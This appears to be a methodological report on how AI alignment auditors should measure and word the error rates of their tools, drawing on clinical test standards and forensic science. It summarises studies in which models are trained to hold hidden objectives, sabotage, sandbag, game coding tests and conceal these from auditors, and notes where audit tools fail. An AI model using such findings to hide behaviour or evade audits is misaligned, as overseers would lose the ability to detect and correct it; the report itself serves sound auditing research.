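Disclosing a specific gap in an audit can change what a reader does. For example, a company that plans to use a model in Korean can commission more tests if it learns that the auditor used only English prompts. Readers learn nothing from a sentence such as "testing was necessarily limited", which is true of any audit because nobody can test every prompt at every layer.

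Auditors can't list gaps they don't know about. Anthropic's staff believed that their first scan covered the relevant transcripts, so they would not have listed the missing set as a gap. They found it because they had to assemble the material for someone else. An auditor should therefore also describe how they decided what material existed and what to search, so that the developer or another auditor has a chance to notice an omission.

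Stating coverage also helps readers tell when a result is out of date. Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings come with explicit conditions under which they are valid, and that they lapse when those conditions no longer hold. If an auditor states that a model had no web access during testing, readers will know that the null result should be rechecked once the developer adds a search tool.

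If an auditor lists fifty gaps, readers could miss the two that matter. The auditor can start with the gaps most likely to change the conclusion and say what it would take to close each one, such as two more days of access or 28,000 more prompts.

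## Reporting accuracy as clinical tests must

Readers need to know how often an auditor's tool was wrong about the material it examined, as well as what the auditor searched. Medical researchers have long had to report error rates for blood tests and scans, and auditors can borrow most of their method.

Researchers compare a new test with a reference standard, the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. For a prenatal blood test, this might be an analysis of the fluid around the fetus. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative.

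### A worked example

Suppose an auditor tests a probe on 80 models. Researchers planted a behaviour in 20 of them through training, so the researchers' records serve as the reference standard.

| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent |
|---|---|---|
| Probe flags the model | 16 | 3 |
| Probe clears the model | 4 | 57 |
| Total | 20 | 60 |

The sensitivity is 16/20, or 80%, and the specificity is 57/60, or 95%. Both figures are uncertain because the auditor tested so few models. The 95% interval runs from 56% to 94% for sensitivity and from 86% to 99% for specificity. If the true sensitivity were 56%, the probe would catch 16 or more of the 20 only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 94%, the probe would catch 16 or fewer about 2.5% of the time.

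A reader of an audit usually wants to know something else, which is how likely a flagged model is to have the behaviour. This is the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common the behaviour is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × rate) / (sensitivity × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate))

If 100 of 1,000 models have the behaviour, the probe flags 80 of them, along with 45 of the 900 that don't. So 80 of the 125 flagged models have the behaviour, or 64%. The probe clears 875 models, and 20 of those (2.3%) have the behaviour. The results change a lot with other rates:

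| Share of models with the behaviour | Chance after a flag | Chance after a clear result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 94% | 17% |

In the trial, 16 of the 19 flagged models (84%) had the behaviour. An auditor shouldn't present this figure as the probe's predictive value, because it depends on the auditor's decision to include the behaviour in a quarter of the models.

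A single figure for the predictive value also leaves out its uncertainty. If 10% of models have the behaviour, the predictive value is 31% when sensitivity and specificity are both at the bottom of their intervals, and 91% when both are at the top. Most of that range comes from specificity. With sensitivity fixed at 80%, the predictive value still runs from 39% to 90%. An auditor who can test more models would therefore often narrow the range more by adding models without the behaviour than by adding models with it.

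### Prenatal screening for rare conditions

Accuracy claims about prenatal screening tests misled people in this way. The tests analyse fragments of fetal DNA in a pregnant person's blood to estimate the risk of genetic conditions. Many laboratories advertised them as "reliable" and "highly accurate". In *Genetic Non-Invasive Prenatal Screening Tests May Have False Results* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that sound evidence might not support these claims, and that some people had ended pregnancies because of a screening result alone.

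The FDA cited 13 studies covering more than 10,000 people. The positive predictive value was about 90% for Down syndrome but ranged from about 2% to 30% for conditions caused by microdeletions, which are small missing pieces of a chromosome. At 2%, 49 of every 50 positive results are false.

A test can produce that many false alarms and still be accurate in the ordinary sense. If a condition affects 1 in 4,000 pregnancies, and a test for it has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, then among 400,000 pregnancies, 100 fetuses have the condition and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags about 400 of the 399,900 fetuses without it. The test is right 99.9% of the time, but only 18% of its positive results are correct.

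The studies also reported that more than 99.9% of negative results were correct. This reassures patients, but when a condition is very rare, it is weak evidence that the test works. In the imagined example, a test that gave everyone a negative result would be right for 3,999 of every 4,000 pregnancies. Likewise, if the behaviour were rare enough, an auditor with a useless tool could truthfully claim that "99.9% of the models we cleared were clean".

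The FDA told doctors to confirm positive results with a diagnostic test before acting on them. Another reason to confirm them is that a screening test can correctly detect an abnormality that is in the placenta but not the fetus. Similarly, a probe can respond to something real in a model's activations that isn't what the auditor was looking for, such as a character's lie in a story.

### What STARD asks researchers to report

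STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy) is the main checklist for studies of diagnostic tests. It first appeared in 2003, and *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) expanded it to 30 items. The table covers the items most relevant to method and limits, including several that *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* describes as specific to studies of test accuracy.

| STARD items | What researchers report | What an auditor could report |
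|---|---|---|
| 3 | The test's intended use, and its role alongside other tests | Whether a flag counts as a finding or only as a reason to look further |
| 6–9 | How, where and when they found and selected patients | How they chose the models or transcripts |
| 10–11 | The test and the reference standard, in enough detail to repeat both | The tool's settings, and how they know which models have the behaviour |
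| 12 | Thresholds, and whether they set them in advance | The same |
| 13 | Whether people reading one test knew the result of the other | Whether people reading the tool's output knew which models had the behaviour |
| 15–16 | How they handled unclear and missing results | The same, including runs that crashed |
| 18 | The planned sample size and the reason for it | The same |
| 21 | How severe the condition was, and what other conditions the remaining patients had | How strong the behaviour was, and what other odd behaviours the clean models had |
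| 22 | The time and any treatment between the two tests | Any retraining or update between the tool's reading and the check |
| 23–24 | The full table of counts, and accuracy with intervals | The same |

The choice of patients can affect accuracy as much as the test does. Bossuyt and colleagues warn that if a study compares sick patients only with healthy people, its results may not hold in a clinic, where patients without the condition often have something else wrong with them. In the worked example, if all 60 clean models were ordinary assistants, the 95% specificity would be weak evidence about models that play villains or negotiate on a user's behalf.

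Sensitivity and specificity also depend on which tests patients have already had. This matters for outside auditors because the models they examine have usually passed the developer's own tests. Any remaining misbehaviour may be the kind such tests miss, so a probe could detect a smaller share of it than it did of planted behaviours in trials.

Researchers who choose a threshold after seeing the results can easily make a test look better than it is. Suppose the four models the probe missed all scored just below its threshold but above every clean model it had cleared. The auditor could lower the threshold slightly and report a sensitivity of 100% with no extra false alarms. The figure would be correct for those 20 models but probably too high for new ones. Under STARD, researchers should therefore separate thresholds they set in advance from those they explored afterwards.

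Unclear results can have a similar effect. Suppose the auditor had tested four more models with the behaviour, and the probe's scores for them were too close to the threshold to call. Sensitivity stays at 80% if the auditor leaves these models out, but falls to 16/24, or 67%, if the auditor counts them as misses. Either choice can be defensible, but readers need to know which one the auditor made.

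Keeping graders unaware of the answer matters most for tools that describe activations in words, because someone has to decide whether a phrase such as "concern about how this will look" counts as a sign of deception. A grader who knows that the model has a planted lie is more likely to count it as one, and so is a language model acting as judge if its prompt reveals the answer.

The 2015 version also added items on study hypotheses, registration and access to the full protocol. Without a stated hypothesis, researchers can more easily present whatever they find in a favourable light. Registration lets readers notice studies or results that were never published. An auditor can get much of this benefit by sending a dated test plan to someone outside the audit before starting, and publishing the plan with the report.

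### The version for tests that use AI

An extension called STARD-AI covers studies in which the diagnostic test is an AI system, such as a program that looks for fractures in X-rays. *Nature Medicine* published it in September 2025, according to EQUATOR Network's *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (2025). The project's protocol, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, explains that much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms had appeared without AI-specific guidance, which made it hard to judge the studies' quality or compare them.

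According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, the additions cover data sources, data annotation and processing, algorithm development, evaluation on outside data, and fairness. All except fairness between groups of patients apply almost unchanged to a probe. Evaluation on outside data is probably the most useful addition for auditors, since probes easily learn the quirks of their training examples.

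STARD-AI has practical drawbacks. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* notes that its extra items make it long enough to put researchers off, that AI may develop faster than the checklist, and that it lacks detailed instructions for authors.

### What the label on a diagnostic kit must contain

STARD applies to research papers. For the diagnostic kits that manufacturers sell, US law sets the contents of the package insert. The FDA regulation *Labeling for in vitro diagnostic products* (2022), usually cited as 21 CFR 809.10, requires manufacturers to give the information in one place and in a fixed order. It includes:

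- a balanced statement of the method's particular merits and limitations;
- the scientific principles behind the test;
- known interfering substances, meaning things in a sample that can distort the result;
- how to calculate the result, with a worked sample calculation;
- the limitations of the procedure, and any results that always call for a further test;
- the range of expected values, and the populations in which the manufacturer established it;
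- performance, such as sensitivity and specificity, measured against a generally accepted method on specimens from normal and abnormal populations, with a summary of the data.

The entry on interfering substances is a good model for auditors because it has to list specific causes of error. For a deception probe, these would include role-play and prompts that mention dishonesty. The rule on further tests is useful too. An auditor could state that a flag from a given tool always needs confirmation by a method that doesn't read activations.

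Neither the regulation nor STARD would have fully prevented the problem with prenatal screening. The regulation doesn't list predictive value among its performance measures, and STARD mentions it only as one of several measures researchers may use. An auditor who follows either should add predictive values at stated base rates.

Manufacturers can ship an unproven kit for testing before its full commercial release, but its label must carry the warning "The performance characteristics of this product have not been established." An auditor could put the same warning beside any tool that nobody has tested on known cases.

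### Tests that laboratories develop for themselves

Auditors who build their own probes are more like laboratories that design and run their own tests than like manufacturers of test kits. The prenatal screening tests in the FDA's warning were laboratory-developed tests of this kind. The FDA considered such tests medical devices, but since 1976 it had generally chosen not to enforce its device rules on them, so most reached patients without its review.

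In May 2024, the FDA changed its definition of diagnostic products to include those that laboratories make. Trade groups sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck the change down. Axios' *Court tosses lab developed test rule* (2025) reports the judge's reasoning that Congress had set up a separate system for overseeing these tests and had never suggested that the FDA could regulate the laboratories. The FDA did not appeal, according to *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025), a notice from the association AABB, which had opposed the rule.

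The FDA restored the old wording on 19 September 2025. In *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025), it estimated that ending the rule would save about $1.4 billion a year and eliminate about $3.7 billion a year in benefits, though the uncertainty ranges for the two figures overlap.

Oversight therefore remains with the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) under CLIA, a 1988 law on clinical laboratories. Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* (2026) explains that the CLIA regulations require a laboratory using an unmodified FDA-cleared test to verify the test's stated performance, and a laboratory that develops or modifies a test to establish the performance itself. In July 2026, CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for comments by 14 September on how laboratories do this. The request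 did not change any rules.

The *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act of 2026*, a bill introduced in the House in May 2026, would permanently exempt these tests from the FDA's device rules. It would instead require laboratories to have evidence that each test is valid for its purpose and to submit a summary of its performance to a central database. Laboratories could also choose to ask an approved third party to confirm that a test meets the standard.

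The distinction in the CLIA regulations suits AI audits. An auditor who downloads a published probe can use a few known cases to check that it performs as its developers reported. An auditor who builds a probe, or moves a published one to another model or layer, has to measure its performance from scratch.

### Whether checklists improve reporting

STARD has improved reporting only modestly. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations of the 25-item 2003 version. Papers published after it appeared reported an average of 1.4 more items than earlier papers (95% interval 0.7 to 2.2).

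Requiring authors to use the checklist may help somewhat more. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory to use STARD* compared papers from 2015 and 2019 and found that the later ones scored 2.2 points higher on a 29-point scale. The best of the 66 papers scored 24.5. This comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the checklist, since reporting may have been improving anyway.

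Researchers tend to report the easier items. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 bedside ultrasound studies. All of them stated their objectives, but on average they reported only 66% of the items, and just five cited STARD in their methods.

Poor reporting often makes it difficult or impossible to judge whether a study's results are sound and apply to other patients, according to *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting of diagnostic accuracy*. A checklist for AI audits would probably bring gains as small as those from the STARD checklist unless whoever commissions or publishes an audit report sends it back when items are missing.

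### What carries over to AI audits

Almost everything that medical researchers report about the test itself applies to an auditor's tool, but auditors lack a comparable population for estimating base rates. Doctors can often estimate how common a condition is among similar patients because they have records of thousands of them. There are few frontier models, they change every few months, and nobody knows what share of them have hidden goals. For a single new model, a base rate of "10%" can only be someone's judgement of how plausible the behaviour is.

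The auditor should therefore give predictive values at several rates, as in the worked example, and explain which rate they find most plausible and why. Readers who disagree can then use the row for another rate. An auditor can avoid choosing a rate by reporting only how much more often the probe flags models with the behaviour than models without it (here 16 times), but readers must then work out for themselves how likely a flagged model is to have the behaviour.

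Audit results are also harder to confirm than clinical ones. A doctor can follow a positive screening result with a diagnostic test, but no comparable test can establish that a frontier model has no hidden behaviour. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, which tumours do not. The models in a trial may also be less independent than patients. If the 20 models with the planted behaviour are all versions of one base model, the uncertainty in the sensitivity is wider than 56% to 94%.

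The comparison with medicine works better when the auditor tests transcripts instead of whole models, because a widely used model produces millions of transcripts. Suppose a probe for invented results flags 200 of 100,000 transcripts, and reviewers check 50 of the flagged ones at random and confirm 20. The probe's predictive value for that traffic is then about 40%, and the auditor didn't need to assume how common invented results are. This works only for behaviour that reviewers can confirm from the record, such as a made-up figure, and not for a hidden motive.

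Sensitivity remains hard to measure this way. If reviewers also check 300 of the 99,800 cleared transcripts and find no missed cases, the upper bound on the rate of missed cases is about 1%, or nearly 1,000 transcripts. The probe caught about 80 real cases, so its sensitivity could be as low as 7%. To narrow this range, the auditor would have to check many more cleared transcripts or test the probe on cases where the answer is already known.

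## Measuring audit tools on models with known hidden behaviours

Nobody knows which frontier models have hidden goals, so an auditor can't use them to measure how often a tool misses one. Researchers instead train a behaviour into a model, usually train the model to hide it, and give the model to investigators who don't know what the behaviour is. The investigators' sensitivity is the share of planted behaviours they find. Researchers call these test models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of humans.

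### The blind auditing game of March 2025

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early game of this kind, which later studies built on. It used reward models, which are programs that imitate human judgement by scoring a language model's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that all 52 errors were real and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models. The researchers also trained it never to reveal this objective.

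Four teams then investigated the model, three with a sample of its training data and one without. To win, a team had to explain that the model was exploiting errors in reward models and list the errors. The three teams with training data succeeded and the fourth failed.

The fastest successful audit took one researcher 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until one led to training documents about reward models' errors. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for the same sentence worked equally well. The SAE did better on the harder question of why the model had put chocolate in an omelette. Searching the data for the recipe returned only other recipes, but features about reward models' errors were active while the model wrote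 the recipe. Switching those features on and off confirmed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

A single game with four teams can't provide an error rate, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from which teams won. The teams investigated only one model, which had a hidden objective, so the game couldn't show how often they would suspect a clean model. The flaws of a real model also may not trace back to a small set of documents.

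### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as inventing citations about AI safety, subtly favouring Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then used two methods to stop the model from confessing: one trained it to imitate answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and the other, called KTO, also penalised confessions. Applying every combination of planting method and confession training to each behaviour produced 56 models.

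The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the model under investigation in all 13 settings, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. In each setting it investigated each model 16 times, for a total of 896 runs per setting. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour.

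| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues raw text outside the chat format | About 35% |
| Text completion, with a second AI model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's messages, with a second AI model varying the context | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the agent's side writes the start of the model's reply, with a second AI model varying it | 51.6% |
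| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering: pushing activations in an "honest" direction | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. The five white-box tools helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and learned to conceal it by imitation. They raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but did worse on average than chat alone on models trained with KTO.

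The white-box tools did help considerably in some cases. On one of the easier models, the agent found a planted scepticism about AI regulation in only one of 16 runs with chat alone, but in 14 with an activation oracle and eight with an SAE. But it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two black-box tools, so an auditor without access to activations could have done just as well.

These figures differ slightly from those Sheshadri and colleagues first published in March 2026, which were about 37% for chat alone and a rise from 0% to 88% for the oracle. They later found that about 11% of the KTO training pairs had mistakenly trained models to write the user's next message after their own reply. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran every experiment. An auditor who cites a benchmark should therefore say which version they used.

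The scoring was also generous. An agent could list nine false suspicions and still succeed, but a real audit report with nine false findings would be nearly useless. The agent did not know the list of 14 behaviours, but the list is now public. Anyone who knew it could name ten at random and include the correct one 71% of the time, which is a higher success rate than the best tool achieved. An auditor who reuses the benchmark should check that the investigator, human or AI, has not seen the list.

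The definition of success can also change an audit's result. Anthropic later released a copy of the model from the 2025 game, built on Llama 3.3 70B. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this copy with extra weights trained to make models describe their own learned behaviours. With these weights, the model's answers described 16 of the 52 habits, up from two, but never mentioned the aim of pleasing reward models. An auditor could report this as a success because it revealed many of the habits, or as a failure because it missed the model's objective.

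### Why good evidence doesn't always lead to the right answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They showed each tool's output to a language model that had been told the planted behaviour and asked it whether the output pointed to that behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but did not help the agent, and the researchers found three reasons for this.

Agents often underused the tools. They never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When they could write the first words of the model's reply, they often chose words that the model would probably have said anyway. This is largely why a second AI model that wrote many varied prompts helped so much.

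Noisy output also distracted agents from methods that would have worked. Honesty steering often produced confessions to faults the model didn't have, and the agents pursued these false leads. Agents with Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from them.

Even with the right evidence, agents could fail to form the right hypothesis. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE showed features related to competitive programming, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for this kind of cheating. The language model in the standalone test already knew the answer, which makes a clue much easier to recognise.

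A tool's error rate is an error rate for the tool and its user together. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to evade audits, and mixed them with two clean versions. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 transcripts per model. On its own, it found only one of the three saboteurs, but a human researcher who used its results identified all five models correctly within two hours.

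The automated auditor had usually flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but it lost the evidence when it combined thousands of notes into one summary. The human recovered the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. This step caught two of the three sabotaging models, and an auditor who reported only that "the tool" caught all three would leave it out.

An auditor should state who or what used the tool, how much time or computing power they had, and whether the error rate and the audit's findings came from the same setup. A team that replaces Claude Haiku 4.5 with a stronger agent may well do better than AuditBench's 58%, but it has to run the test to find out.

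### How the planting method changes the results

The same behaviour can be easy or hard to find depending on how researchers planted it. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that learned the behaviour from documents and learned to conceal it by imitation. The average was 22.2% for models that learned from demonstrations and were trained with KTO, and nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone on these models. The best tool succeeded 58.0% of the time overall, but its rates were above 80% on models trained on documents and averaged about 31% on models trained on demonstrations.

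These gaps might simply reflect how strongly each model showed its behaviour. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this by planting three harmless habits in small models in seven ways. One habit was mentioning submarines whenever military matters came up. They adjusted the training so that the versions showed each habit about equally often.

Large differences remained. Auditing with activation oracles identified the right habit 41.1% of the time in these models, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned the habit by imitating one of them. The ranking of training methods changed with the habit, the tool and the base model. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the results.

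Szablewski and colleagues also introduced one version of each habit during a model's original training, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise. This version was often among the hardest to detect. The tools generally did best when they could compare a model with a copy that lacked the habit, but an auditor of a frontier model may have no such copy.

Part of the problem may be that planting a behaviour damages the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined 80 models from an earlier project that had learned a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car. Training had taught them to answer only yes or no, and when someone asked one of them to explain its decision, it gave no reasons. An auditor who questioned it would fail to find the rule, but that failure would be weak evidence of how well questioning works on a normal model.

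Wang and colleagues propose checking that a test model shows the planted behaviour reliably, keeps the original model's general abilities, and produces natural-looking text and activations. They then planted racial, gender and age biases in medical models and had an AI auditor investigate 163 of them. Models with the racial bias revealed more of it through their activations when they had kept more of their medical accuracy, but models with the gender bias revealed less when they had kept more of their conversational ability. These are only correlations, but they suggest that damage to a test model's abilities can make an audit tool look better or worse than it is.

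Wang and colleagues reduced the damage by averaging the weights of the trained model and the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

In one model with the age bias, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as strong, but lowering it to 0.6 made the bias too weak to use. As q fell, the model regained medical accuracy and its reasoning became harder to tell from the original model's.

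Rankings of tools also change from one test to another. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that when AI agents played the 2025 auditing game, SAEs and other interpretability tools were key to winning, along with searching the training data. But in AuditBench, SAEs provided little benefit overall. An auditor who had seen only one of these results could easily choose the wrong tool.

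An auditor should therefore report error rates separately for each method of planting the behaviour. It should also describe the base model, how researchers taught the test models to conceal the behaviour, how often the models showed it, and how much general ability they lost. If all the test models came from one recipe, the auditor should say so before giving the error rate.

### Whether imperfect error rates are better than none

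These error rates may not apply to real models at all. Karvonen and colleagues say it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones, and in their test on natural behaviours, none of three white-box tools improved on using the transcript alone. It is also unclear whether tests on planted behaviours overstate or understate how well a tool finds natural ones. Narrow training can leave traces in activations that make a planted behaviour unusually easy to find. But a model directly trained to conceal something may be harder to catch than one that reasons its way to concealment, because it doesn't need to write that reasoning down.

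Even so, a rough error rate is more useful to readers than none. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and an auditor finds nothing with a tool that never raises false alarms. If the tool's sensitivity is 87%, the chance falls to about 1.5%. If its sensitivity is 31%, the chance falls only to about 7%. These sensitivities are roughly what the best tool achieved on AuditBench's easiest models and on its models trained on demonstrations. Readers who see both figures can tell that the null result might be strong or very weak evidence that the behaviour is absent, while many readers who see neither would assume the evidence is strong.

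Tests on planted behaviours also expose mistakes that are hard to predict from how a tool works. Honesty steering, for example, lowered the agent's success rate by 13 percentage points, even though it seems likely to help an auditor.

Auditors who test their tools on planted behaviours can make the tests more realistic by adding natural behaviours that other researchers have already found. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. Their method briefly trains a small share of a model's adjustable weights on examples of a behaviour, and they expected a model to learn the behaviour faster if it already had it. An earlier search had found that the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code it never ran, but had found no prompts that made it lash out angrily or recommend hard drugs. Training 5%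 of the adjustable weights produced false claims at 64% of the level reached by training all of them. For the other two behaviours, the figure was zero.

Few natural hidden behaviours are known, and those are probably easier to find than average, since some other method has already found them. Kane and colleagues also did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit. Still, a tool's error rates deserve more trust if it works on both planted and known natural behaviours than if it works only on planted ones.

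### Which clean models to include

An auditor also needs to test its tools on clean models, because a tool that flagged every model would have perfect sensitivity. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so success rates on AuditBench don't measure how often a tool flags a clean model.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) shows that investigators can do badly when the clean models are realistic. In a game at the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared two models that deliberately underperformed on tests and three clean models that did not. A clean model could score at most five percentage points below the model it came from, since a larger drop might be hidden underperformance. But the team could give clean models odd traits. One used too many double negatives, another switched languages while reasoning, and the third was a small model with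 extra layers that only made it look larger.

After 160 person-hours, the investigators had wrongly flagged all three clean models and missed one of the two underperformers, Cedar. They wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". When they could also retrain the models, they caught Cedar and cleared one of the clean models, but they lost confidence in their correct verdict on the other underperformer and finished with two of the five right.

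Different clean models test for different kinds of false alarm:

| Clean model | What a false alarm on it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The original model, before any planting | The tool reacts to ordinary features of the model |
| A twin with the same training except for the behaviour | The tool reacts to signs of extra training |
| A model with harmless odd habits | The investigator mistakes strangeness for misconduct |
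| A model with common faults, such as careless errors | The investigator can't tell general unreliability from the behaviour in question |
| A model with a different planted behaviour | The tool detects that something is wrong but not what |

Audit tools are especially worth testing on twins, which are pairs of models that perform almost identically on harmless data, although only one has a hidden harmful behaviour. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) describes a game built around such pairs. Kane and colleagues made five pairs and tried ten known tricks for getting a model to reveal its hidden behaviour. Each trick drew out the behaviour about as often from the twin without it as from the twin that had it. Without the twins for comparison, the researchers could have counted many of these responses as successful detections.

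A clean model that behaves too well makes the test too easy. In the study by Treutlein and colleagues, the two clean models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. If the researchers had used the released Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the clean model, the automated auditor's average scores would have distinguished all three saboteurs from it, and the auditor would have seemed to need no human help.

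Testing models with other planted behaviours can help show whether a specific accusation is evidence of the behaviour it names. Shenoy and colleagues' extra weights led two deliberately underperforming models to claim some kind of underperformance in 33.0% of responses, but models with unrelated planted behaviours made the same claim in 15.8%. The claim is therefore some evidence of underperformance, but an auditor who reported only the 33.0% would make that evidence look much stronger than it is.

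A test with few clean models also can't show that the false-alarm rate is low. Treutlein and colleagues' researcher classified all five models correctly, but with two clean models, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 78% (from (1 − p)² = 0.05). With three saboteurs, the 95% lower bound on sensitivity is 37%. To show that the false-alarm rate is below about 5%, an auditor would need to test 59 independent clean models with no false alarms. The investigator also shouldn't know how many of the models are clean, because someone who knows that three of five are clean can clear the three that look least suspicious.

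## How to word the finding, from the record of forensic science

An auditor can measure a tool's error rates carefully and still mislead readers with the wording of the result. For decades, forensic experts told US juries that a hair, a bullet or a fingerprint came from the defendant, often with far more confidence than any study supported.

### The FBI's review of hair testimony

Before DNA testing of hair became routine at the FBI around 2000, its examiners used a microscope to judge whether a hair from a crime scene looked like the suspect's. The FBI agreed to review its old cases after the exoneration of three men whom juries had convicted partly because of examiners' testimony about these comparisons.

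Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015) gives the early results. The government identified nearly 3,000 cases, of which the FBI had reviewed about 500 by March 2015. In 268 of the reviewed cases, an examiner had testified against the defendant at trial, and in 257 of those (96%) the testimony contained erroneous statements. At least 35 of the defendants had received death sentences, and the FBI found errors in 33 of their cases. Twenty-six of the 28 examiners had made erroneous statements in testimony or laboratory reports.

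The errors fell into three categories, according to Wisconsin Watch's *Hair analysis* (2017). Some examiners stated or implied that a hair could have come from only one person. Some gave a statistical weight that they had no data to support. Others cited the number of hairs or cases they had worked on as if it measured accuracy.

The 96% measures how often examiners overstated their findings, not how often they matched a hair to the wrong person. The FBI had studied the second question in 2002 by running DNA tests on hairs that its examiners had matched under the microscope, and 11% of those matches turned out to be between hairs from different people. Jurors would have understood the value of a match much better if they had heard that the two hairs looked alike and that DNA tests had contradicted about one in nine such matches.

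An AI auditor can easily make the same three errors. One is to write that activations "show deception" when role-play could produce the same reading. Another is to report a probe's AUROC of 0.98 as "98% certain". The third is to cite the team's 200 previous audits as evidence of accuracy when the team hasn't learned which of its verdicts were right.

### The reports of 2009 and 2016

In 2009, the National Academy of Sciences published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, a report Congress had requested. It concluded that much forensic evidence reached courts "without any meaningful scientific validation". It attributed this more to fragmented laboratories, uneven training and a shortage of published research than to a few bad analysts.

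The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, known as PCAST, followed in 2016 with a report on methods for matching a sample to its source. It distinguishes two kinds of validity:

- Foundational validity means that a method can be reliable in principle. Several groups must have tested it under conditions like those of its intended use, and measured how often it gives wrong answers.
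- Validity as applied means that the method was reliable in a particular case. The examiner must be able to use the method, must actually have followed it, and must not claim more than the tests support.

A method can have the first kind of validity without the second. After the 2004 train bombing in Madrid, an FBI examiner wrongly declared with "100 percent certainty" that a fingerprint from the scene belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American in Oregon. The examiner had first marked seven points on the print from the scene, then reinterpreted five of them to fit Mayfield's. PCAST therefore wants examiners to finish and record their analysis of a crime-scene print before they see the suspect's.

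An AI audit report should give evidence both that a probe is valid and that the auditor applied it correctly. A published trial of the probe is evidence only of the first, so the auditor must also show that they used the probe as the trial did.

PCAST also separates objective methods, which leave little to judgement, from subjective ones. Researchers can check an objective method step by step. To test a subjective method, they have to give many examiners samples whose source the researchers know and count the wrong answers. Forensic scientists call this a black-box study because it ignores how the examiners reach their answers. The term is unrelated to black-box access to a model. Deciding whether an NLA's description suggests deception is subjective in PCAST's sense, even though software wrote the description.

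### Error rates and their upper bounds

PCAST found two properly designed studies of fingerprint examiners and one of firearms examiners. The table covers comparisons of samples from different sources in which the examiner reached a definite conclusion.

| Study | Wrong matches | Estimated rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, FBI (2011) | 6 of 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Fingerprints, Miami-Dade police (2014) | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
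| Firearms, Ames Laboratory (2014) | 22 of 1,443 | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |

PCAST wants jurors to hear the upper bound on the error rate, because the true rate could reasonably be that high. Jurors expect a much lower one. In one study, mock jurors guessed that fingerprint examiners make a false match once in 5.5 million comparisons, and a former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit had testified to one error in 11 million.

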